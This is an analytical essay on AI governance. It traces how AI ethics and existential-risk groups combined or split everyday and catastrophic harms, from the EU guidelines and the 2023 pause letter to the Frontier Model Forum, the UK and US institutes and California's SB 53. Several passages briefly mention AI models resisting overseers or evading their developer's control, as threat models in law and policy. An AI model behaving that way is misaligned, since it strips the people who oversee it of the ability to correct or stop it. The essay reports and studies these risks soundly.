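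Ochigame thought companies were using bias and fairness as cover, which complicates the suspicion that existential-risk groups took up everyday harms to look respectable. He also listed the AI Now Institute among the bodies that had taken money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. AI Now left superintelligence out of its programme, so a narrower agenda did not protect a group from the charge. Yet AI Now still told public agencies to stop using systems that outsiders could not inspect, and the Partnership later opposed one prison risk score outright, so taking company money does not determine what an institute will say. Ochigame accepted that some of the research was useful.

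### Who objected to superintelligence in Brussels?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused the European Commission's expert group of ethics washing while he was still a member. In slides for the European Parliament, about three weeks before the final guidelines came out, Metzinger (2019) described them as "strongly industry-dominated" and reported that no non-negotiable red lines were left. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 26 of the 52 experts came from companies or their lobby associations and only four were specialists in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had been in charge of defining the red lines. They held several workshops and proposed limits on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, facial recognition and AI that hides what it is. Industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the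 whole text.

The objections to the passage on long-term risks reportedly came from academics, however, not companies. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. The article draws on interviews with members of the group but does not include a response from Dignum or Floridi. If the account is right, the mention of superintelligence put off the people whose presence made the guidelines credible as ethics, even though Metzinger himself considered the scenarios very unlikely and asked only that the group not ignore them.

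Metzinger therefore thought the guidelines too weak on both present and distant dangers. In an op-ed, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. In a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström, who had helped him draft some of the deleted material, endorsed Metzinger's claim that industry cultivates ethical debate to buy time. Both critics saw the removal of catastrophic risk from a text that had combined it with everyday harms as part of the ethics washing.

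Metzinger, the guidelines' fiercest critic, also called them the best in the world on the subject. Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, another member of the group, was milder in her criticism. In *Laying down the law on AI*, her organisation supported the guidelines' values and objectives but wanted the EU to move on from voluntary ethics to human rights.

### AI researchers and governments

A broad agenda seems to have helped these groups' credibility with AI researchers at first. Both sceptics and supporters of Bostrom signed the 2015 open letter, and many AI researchers later signed the 23 Asilomar principles. Some of them might not have signed a text only about superintelligence. But their signatures don't show which principles persuaded them, and Dan Weld signed while calling the fear of superhuman AI a distraction.

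Some people outside computer science had the same reservation. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, found that experts disliked the common stories about AI. They thought that stories about superintelligence were important but could distract from pressing issues. One humanities scholar said that the thought experiments of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were vivid and easy to talk about but did not necessarily describe the greatest risk.

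By 2023 researchers no longer needed to introduce catastrophic risk through everyday topics. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading AI scientists and company heads, and it named no everyday harms. The subject had become more respectable, and the release of ChatGPT six months earlier is a more obvious reason for that than the 2017 principles.

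Governments followed a similar course. Before 2020, official documents that raised AGI or existential threats tended to play them down. California's legislature was an exception in August 2018, when it passed a resolution supporting the 23 Asilomar principles, including the one on existential risk. The resolution is some evidence that a combined list could win over officials, although it doesn't show which principles persuaded them. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, raised the subject at the United Nations that month.

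The wording of warnings also affected how credible they seemed. A House of Lords committee was willing to discuss both catastrophic and everyday harms, but judged that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policy-makers from more immediate issues, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. It thought that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out, and mentioned the rapid and uncontrollable spread of dangerous capabilities (*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises its findings).

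### The open quarrel of 2023

The argument between the two communities became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. The letter also combined the two kinds of harm. In it, the institute asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda and automate away all jobs, and then whether they should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. The extinction statement followed in May.

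AI ethics researchers attacked both. Meredith Whittaker, who had co-founded AI Now, argued in an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that low-paid workers, disabled people, Black people and others were already at risk, and that focusing on the long term implied that harm to them did not matter until it also reached the most privileged people. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that talk of human extinction drew attention away from demonstrated harms and served technology companies. An editorial in Nature made much the same argument. On 30 October, two days before the British government's AI summit, 122 NGOs wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to protest that industry voices dominated the debate and that it neglected problems affecting the people the NGOs represented.

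The pause letter's questions about jobs and propaganda did little to soften this reception. The Future of Life Institute's earlier Asilomar principles on privacy and shared prosperity had not earned it much goodwill among these critics either, perhaps because they omitted discrimination.

In two critiques, academics went further and questioned whether the fear of extinction belonged in the discussion at all. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, thought it problematic by three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker means it, and whether it fits the norms of the setting. On truth, they argued that believers in AGI wrongly treat intelligence as something that a brain's matter produces and that engineers could therefore reproduce. Their view is a respectable one in the philosophy of mind,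 but Bostrom's argument depends on what a machine can do. A machine that plans well enough to resist its overseers would be dangerous whether or not philosophers called it intelligent.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres focused on where the fear of AI catastrophe came from. In 2024 they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four hope technology will transform human beings or spread them into space, and the last three supply the methods and moral reasoning behind much work on existential risk. Gebru and Torres traced these movements back to eugenics and argued that they drive both the race to build AGI and the warnings about it. Anyone who accepts this history has good reason to distrust an organisation from that background, even if it adopts many principles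 on fairness.

The history cannot settle whether the danger is real, because people whose ideas have a bad history can still be right about a risk. The history also fits some of the people involved poorly. Westerstrand and colleagues, who are themselves hostile to the extinction argument, point out that effective altruism and longtermism have no membership lists and that some people who fear extinction probably belong to neither. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* also uses the term TESCREAL critically, but describes both the "doomers" and those who want to speed AI up as sincere.

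Defenders of work on extinction risk also answered Nature. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial using the ordinary risk-assessment principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. That is a good reply to anyone who calls the risk merely hypothetical, but it does not address Whittaker's objection about whose suffering counts as urgent.

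### Does one worry distract from the other?

Most of these critics relied on the factual claim that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. Versions of it go back at least to Kate Crawford's articles of 2016. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim step by step. One version holds that talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment and so draws attention away from its harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. It also finds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to keep those harms quiet. But it accepts that some distraction is possible when people discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms. By that test, a text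 that covers both kinds of harm is less likely to distract than a warning about extinction alone.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

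Participants in the three treatment groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated the harms, in some cases by how capable AI was of causing them, and in others by how likely they were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

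These were the effects of reading about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and a dash means the study gave no comparable figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
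| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, and in most cases their ratings of immediate harms rose or hardly changed. The exception was the impact rating in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points, just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check earlier results, and the fall did not recur. The third study's results alone make a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

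So the experiments are fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract people from bias and job loss. They are weaker evidence about months of such coverage, because participants read five headlines once. Participants could also rate themselves very worried about every harm in the table, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. No group read about both kinds of harm together, so the effect of a combined message is untested. The study also measured worry about AI, not trust in the organisations that issue the warnings.

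*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation, which many critics had in mind. People worried about extinction received the finding more warmly, though one post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took it as confirmation but objected that Hoes had publicised it with the phrase "sci-fi doom". Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

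Campaigners may reach people better by talking about everyday harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about lost work, damaged relationships and mental health. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they have practical experience of the problem and a stake in the answer. Baum gave existential-risk researchers similar advice years earlier, but about reaching computer scientists rather than the public.

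### How the two sides describe each other now

In September 2025, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They wrote that they took long-term risks seriously, including those from highly powerful systems, but objected to the reasoning that effective altruists and longtermists use to rank such risks.

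If a trillion people might live in the future, then on that reasoning reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million counts as saving a million lives, which outweighs nearly all present harms. Loi and colleagues make two main objections. The first is that the probabilities are personal judgements about something that has never happened, although they look as precise as the odds of a coin toss. The second is that rights do not fit into the sum, because a larger benefit elsewhere cannot cancel a violation of someone's dignity. They conclude that near-term and long-term work could inform each other in theory, but that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while one side uses a method that always puts extinction first.

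This objection is more precise than the complaint about distraction, and it applies directly to the Asilomar principles, under which effort should be proportional to "expected impact". AlgorithmWatch could sign a text that listed both harms, but it could hardly sign one that weighed them by this formula. Its argument is weaker against people who expect a catastrophe within about a decade, because they can make their case without counting people not yet born.

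Some longtermist proposals would have hurt AI companies' present business, which contradicts Loi and colleagues' further claim that longtermists conveniently choose risks that do not threaten it. A six-month pause would have cost the leading developers a great deal. The Center for AI Safety also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on those developers, but the governor rejected it.

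Journalists and commentators were still separating catastrophic harms from everyday ones in 2026. In September, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. Opponents of regulation have also used the word "distraction". According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". AI ethics researchers who use the word, however, generally want more regulation.

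Suspicion of the companies has also spread to people who want to stop superintelligence. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should lead instead. His complaint resembles the one Access Now and Ochigame made about the Partnership, though they were concerned with everyday harms.

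The Future of Life Institute has looked for allies outside the industry. In March 2026 it announced a set of shared principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the press release by Hardin (2026), stressed that the supporters came from across the political spectrum. The organisations behind the declaration include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence. Unions and churches answer to their own members, so their support is harder to dismiss as ethics washing than a technology company's would be. Their support shows that they were willing to appear beside groups that fear extinction, but not that they rank the dangers in the same way.

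## Which later safety bodies dropped everyday harms, and did the earlier combination cause it?

Several of the best-known efforts on frontier AI safety left out discrimination, privacy and jobs, either from the start or within two years. They include the Frontier Model Forum, the British and American testing institutes, California's law on advanced models and the safety policies of the leading AI companies. The people who set them up drew on people and methods from the combined agendas of 2016 to 2020, but there is little evidence that those agendas caused the later narrowing. National security, American politics and a new habit of defining severe harm by a number of deaths explain more of it.

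### The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most capable models, on 26 July 2023. Google and Microsoft had also founded the Partnership on AI. Dario Amodei, who sat on the Partnership's first board while he worked at OpenAI, helped launch the Forum as head of Anthropic.

Anthropic (2023) and the other three companies did not mention bias, privacy or employment in their founding statement. The Partnership had included all three in its goals or programme.

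| Subject | Partnership on AI, 2016–2017 | Frontier Model Forum, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI in general, including products in use | Models more capable than the best then existing |
| Who can join | Companies, universities, nonprofits | Companies that develop and deploy frontier models |
| Who governs | A board split equally between companies and outsiders | An executive board set up by the companies, plus an advisory board |
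| Fairness | One of six programme areas | Not mentioned |
| Privacy | A promise in the tenets | Not mentioned |
| Work | One of six programme areas | Not mentioned |
| Safety | Mainly hospitals and transport | Tests of models, resistance to attack, interpretability, scalable oversight |
| AI for social good | One of six programme areas | Climate change, cancer detection, cyber threats |
| Sharing information | Best practice among members | Best practice, and risks, with governments too |

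The companies did not mention extinction or catastrophe either. Brad Smith of Microsoft came closest, saying that companies must make sure AI "remains under human control". But their research list would have been familiar to anyone in the AI safety community, and their definition of a frontier model kept the Forum away from most of the software that people had complained about. The definition required a model to exceed the abilities of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes everything already on sale, and on any reading it excludes a simple scoring program such as COMPAS.

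The change in membership may matter as much as the change in subject. As a member of the Partnership, Access Now could argue with Microsoft about facial recognition. It could not join the Forum, whose founders offered civil society groups consultation and possible places on an advisory board. After Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, the Forum included four of the Partnership's six founding companies, while campaigners had no vote.

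The founders presented the Forum as an addition to the Partnership, writing that the Partnership continued to make important contributions and that they would look for ways to support it. So the companies had divided the work rather than disowned the everyday harms. They had left those harms to the Partnership and given frontier safety to the Forum, which they controlled much more tightly.

### Britain's institute gives up bias

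The British government, by contrast, started with both sets of harms. When it launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to test for risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would handle those through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

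Kyle removed a promise that the institute had barely begun to keep. He insisted that the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, while Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned". Ian Hogarth, who chairs the government institute, said its focus had been on security "from the start", as Fortune (2025) reported. The launch announcement contradicts him, but the institute's practice mostly supports him. Its first published test results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, autonomous agents and the strength of models' safeguards, but not bias.

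He removed questions of rights and speech, which are politically contentious and belong to other parts of government. He kept fraud and child abuse, which happen every day, so his division did not neatly separate catastrophes from everyday harms. He also kept loss of control, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. A regulator of discrimination might reasonably find this division worse than the old one, since it makes a biased model another department's responsibility even when the institute is already testing that model.

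In late 2026 the institute tests models before release, publishes research and works with other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The institute still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access is under threat. The AI Security Institute's website features a comparison of open and closed models at hacking, which found the best open ones four to seven months behind, and a large study of how chatbots persuade people. Persuasion by chatbots affects ordinary users as well as national security, so some work on social effects has continued since the institute was renamed.

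### America's centre changes its name twice

The American AI Safety Institute opened under President Biden inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as weapons and cyber attacks. President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. That March, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners, deleting "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them and asking them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

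In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would study "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government.

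So bias stayed on the American agenda, but the term now meant something different. When the centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek later that year, it measured how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. That is legitimate to test, but it has little to do with whether a program treats black and white defendants alike.

Some supporters of the old institute thought long-term risk had lost priority too. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a move away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards speed and competition. On that reading, the Trump administration put security threats that officials could already identify ahead of both catastrophic risk and everyday harms.

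The centre kept testing models, and by the time it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks in October through a partnership with the centre.

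By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its new term for AI in general, not for the far-superhuman machine that Bostrom meant. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

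The centre is small and politically exposed. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular systems, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. The centre still consults the public on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", how much more a person can do with AI than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

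### California's threshold of fifty people

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's law on the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Lawmakers had to define "catastrophic risk", a term the Asilomar drafters left undefined.

In the wording that the California Assembly analysed, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

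- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Lawmakers excluded information that people can already get elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later modifications, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. (The same summary gives the threshold as "50 or more" people, but the bill requires more than 50.)

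Applying the definition to some invented cases, all involving a model large enough to qualify, shows how much it leaves out:

| Case | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes | More than 50 deaths in one incident, with a listed cause |
| An unsupervised agent hacks a bank and causes $2 billion in losses | Probably | Over $1 billion, if the losses count as property |
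| The same attack causes $900 million in losses | No | Below the threshold |
| Advice from the model contributes to 60 deaths in separate conversations over a year | Probably not | Sixty incidents, and perhaps no listed cause |
| A hiring system unlawfully rejects 100,000 applicants | No | No deaths, injuries or property damage |
| Many companies gradually hand decisions to AI until people can't take them back | Probably not | No single incident |

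Most AI ethics researchers would expect the law to miss an everyday harm like the hiring case. The last case should trouble AI safety researchers too, since a slow loss of control might be permanent and still never produce an incident to report. Lawmakers did regulate the hazards that worry the AI safety community, but they set the threshold far below anything existential. Fifty-one serious injuries would meet it, which is the scale of a bad industrial accident.

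California did not abandon everyday harms when it passed SB 53. Its rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect on 1 October 2025, two days after Newsom signed the bill. A state, unlike a nonprofit with one programme budget, can address catastrophic and everyday harms separately because it has many laws and agencies.

### Company policies and the assessors inside

The leading companies had set a similar but higher threshold earlier. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses almost the same figures for severe harm. Both companies have other policies on discrimination, privacy and deception, so here too the everyday harms moved to a different document.

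Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. In 2023 the company tracked persuasion alongside weapons, hacking and autonomy, but in 2025 it removed persuasion and left it to its usage rules and other safeguards. The British institute's study shows that researchers can measure persuasion, so the requirements that harm be severe and either sudden or irreversible probably did more to exclude it than the requirement that it be measurable.

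In late 2026 two companies let outsiders check such work from inside. In October Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six people from METR had access similar to its employees'. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". All four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

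All four organisations work mainly on understanding models' abilities and behaviour. None was founded to study discrimination, privacy or employment. But an assessor who can test a model for hidden aims could use the same access to test whether it ranks job applicants unfairly. Embedded assessment offers the access that supporters of fairness audits have long wanted, if companies and assessors agree to use it for that.

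### The Future of Life Institute after Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, published a statement in October 2025 calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The Asilomar principles, which Yoshua Bengio signed along with the 2025 statement, had allowed superintelligence eight years earlier, provided it served widely shared ideals and all of humanity.

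The demand was narrow, but the institute gave broad reasons for it, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction. Discrimination is missing, as it had been in 2015 and 2017. The institute also regularly grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, which has one category for current harms and another for existential safety. So it did not drop everyday harms as the Forum did, but it stopped asking for a separate remedy for each and instead used them as reasons for a single ban.

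This kind of combination avoids the budget problem that earlier groups had, because a union worried about jobs and a researcher worried about extinction can support the same prohibition without dividing any money. It does much less for people already harmed by present systems, since even a complete ban on superintelligence would not affect COMPAS or any successor to it.

### What the founders gave as their reasons

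In public, the Forum's founders praised the Partnership, Kyle cited security and what the public expected of such an institute, and Lutnick blamed censorship and regulation. None of them argued that earlier groups had failed because they covered too many harms. If the earlier combination had driven people to make narrower bodies, some founders should have said so, at least after the quarrel of 2023 made such complaints acceptable.

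The Future of Life Institute, a founder of the combined agenda, came closest to such a complaint when it declared part of that agenda a failure. In its 2023 pause letter, it quoted the Asilomar principle on planning for advanced AI, then wrote that "this level of planning and management is not happening". But the institute was objecting that companies had ignored a voluntary promise, and they could have ignored a list about extinction alone just as easily.

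Private motives may have differed. Amodei saw from the Partnership's board how little a body of that kind would do about advanced AI, and Microsoft had shared one with people who wanted to ban its products. Either experience could have made a smaller body attractive. This is a guess, and company executives also have ordinary reasons to prefer a body they control.

The Forum's research programme grew out of an older, narrower technical agenda. It includes scalable oversight, a term from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author was Amodei. *Concrete Problems* acknowledged privacy, fairness and economic effects in its introduction, then set them aside to focus on accidents. This technical agenda existed before the Partnership first met and continued throughout the period at OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, so the later bodies could adopt it without having to separate it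 from the combined agendas.

### A report that did leave descendants

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* is the best evidence that later safety bodies descended from a combined project. Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and nearly sixty other people published it in April 2020. They came from about thirty organisations and included staff of the Partnership on AI, researchers on privacy and fairness, and specialists in extreme risk. Peter Eckersley, Carina Prunkl, Charlotte Stix and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were among them.

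Their starting point was that ethics principles are worth little if outsiders can't check whether a developer follows them. They opened with questions that different people might ask. Can a user verify what a translation service promises about privacy? Can a regulator trace the cause of a self-driving car crash? Can a developer find out whether its competitors are cutting corners? The same methods of checking could help with all of these, so the two communities did not have to agree on which question mattered most. They made ten recommendations, most of which have something similar in the later institutions:

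| Recommendation in 2020 | Later counterpart | What became of everyday harms |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by third parties | Government tests before release; embedded assessors | Mostly outside the tests |
| Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults | Company and government tests for help with weapons and hacking | Other teams and policies handle most of them |
| Rewards for finding bias and safety problems | Rewards for breaking models' safeguards | Bias rewards remained rare, although Twitter tried one in 2021 |
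| Sharing of incidents | Reports to the state under SB 53 | Only critical safety incidents count |
| Precise measurement of computing power | SB 53's threshold for frontier models | Simple scoring programs fall far below it |
| Better tools for protecting personal data | None in the bodies described above | Dropped |

Shared methods are weak evidence by themselves, because most of these have several origins. Armies and computer security teams practised red teaming long before 2020. *Gender Shades* (2018), an outside audit by the fairness researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had already found that commercial programs that classify faces by gender had error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's law also has a more direct source, since Biden's order had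 used it two years earlier.

What the people involved did later is better evidence. Elizabeth Barnes, a co-author of the 2020 report, founded the group that became METR. Jade Leung, another co-author, became chief technology officer of the British institute. Stix, who had argued with Maas for agreement across the two communities, went to Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in July 2023, three weeks before the Forum appeared, argued for standards, registration and safety tests for the most capable models. Seven of the 2020 report's authors helped write it, as did Eric Horvitz, the Partnership's founding co-chair, and Jess Whittlestone.

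The later narrow projects can be traced to a combined one, from which they inherited mostly ways to check developers' claims. This doesn't show that the combined project caused the narrowing. The 2020 paper tied its methods to privacy and bias as well as to severe risks. Those who later adopted the methods chose which harms to apply them to, and neither audits nor incident reports required them to leave out discrimination. Many of the paper's authors had also worked on extreme risks before 2020 and would probably have sought frontier-safety jobs anyway.

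### Other causes

ChatGPT's release created demand for action on AI, which explains the timing of these bodies better than it explains their scope. The British government announced its first AI taskforce, the forerunner of the institute, in April 2023, five months after the release. But ChatGPT also made people worry about cheating, disinformation and jobs, and other institutions responded with much wider agendas, as the EU did in its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

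National security explains more of the choice. Governments have agencies that work to stop weapons attacks and hacking, and they need to know what a new model can do before an enemy uses it. Equality bodies and courts handle discrimination, usually after it has happened. The security agencies' influence has also grown. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency sets classified standards for models' hacking abilities and decides which models meet them. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement because outsiders cannot catch mistakes. An agency of this kind would have little need for a fairness programme even if the Partnership on AI had never existed.

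American politics is the clearest cause of the change in the United States. Within five months, officials who had no part in the earlier agendas revoked the order, deleted the words from the research agreement and renamed the institute. American politics probably mattered in Britain too. Kyle made his announcement in the same week that Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Fortune noted the similarity of their messages. But the timing is suggestive at best, because the British institute had already been concentrating on security tests for a year when Vance spoke.

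These programmes excluded bias because their threshold required a harm to be sudden, physical or financial, and very large, whereas discrimination usually reaches people one decision at a time. The need for measurable tests does not explain the exclusion, because discrimination is among the easiest AI harms to measure. ProPublica's reporters measured it for COMPAS with court records, while nobody has a settled test for whether a model would resist human control. If ease of measurement had decided the matter, the programmes would have kept bias and dropped loss of control. Ease of measurement can explain only why they left out vaguer social harms, such as the slow erosion of public debate.

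Most of this narrowing would probably have happened without the combined agendas. The British and American governments had security reasons for it, and companies could build on technical work that had always been separate. The agendas may have made it easier for the Forum's founders. Because the Partnership on AI already existed, they could point to it as the place where others were dealing with the wider effects of AI, and leave those effects out of the Forum's remit without appearing to deny them.

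## Which later bodies kept both sets of harms together, and how has that gone?

The European Union went further than any other later institution. It put both sets of harms into one law, the AI Act of 2024, and gave most of those harms their own rules, supervisors and fines. The international AI summits covered both sets when they began in 2023, but in 2026 governments signed one declaration that named no risks and another that covered only the most capable models. The expert report that came out of the first summit dropped bias and privacy in its second edition. The Partnership on AI still covers both sets, and so does a newer scientific association, but neither can make a developer do anything.

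Listing a harm doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. It helps to ask whether a particular person or office has to deal with the harm, whether there is an agreed way to assess it, and whether a developer who neglects it faces any consequences. The Asilomar principle on catastrophic risk, for example, provides none of these.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as participants, including the United States and China. It calls fairness, bias, privacy, human rights and accountability, among other issues, "critically important". It then turns to models at the "frontier" of AI and describes their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

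At Bletchley, the governments promised more on frontier risks than on bias and privacy. On frontier risks, they resolved to intensify their cooperation, build a shared scientific understanding, develop tests and support a research network. On bias and privacy, they welcomed work in "existing fora". Their list of harms did not include lost jobs. Sceptics could accept bias on this list as a problem for others to handle, as they could with superintelligence in most of the lists of 2016 to 2020.

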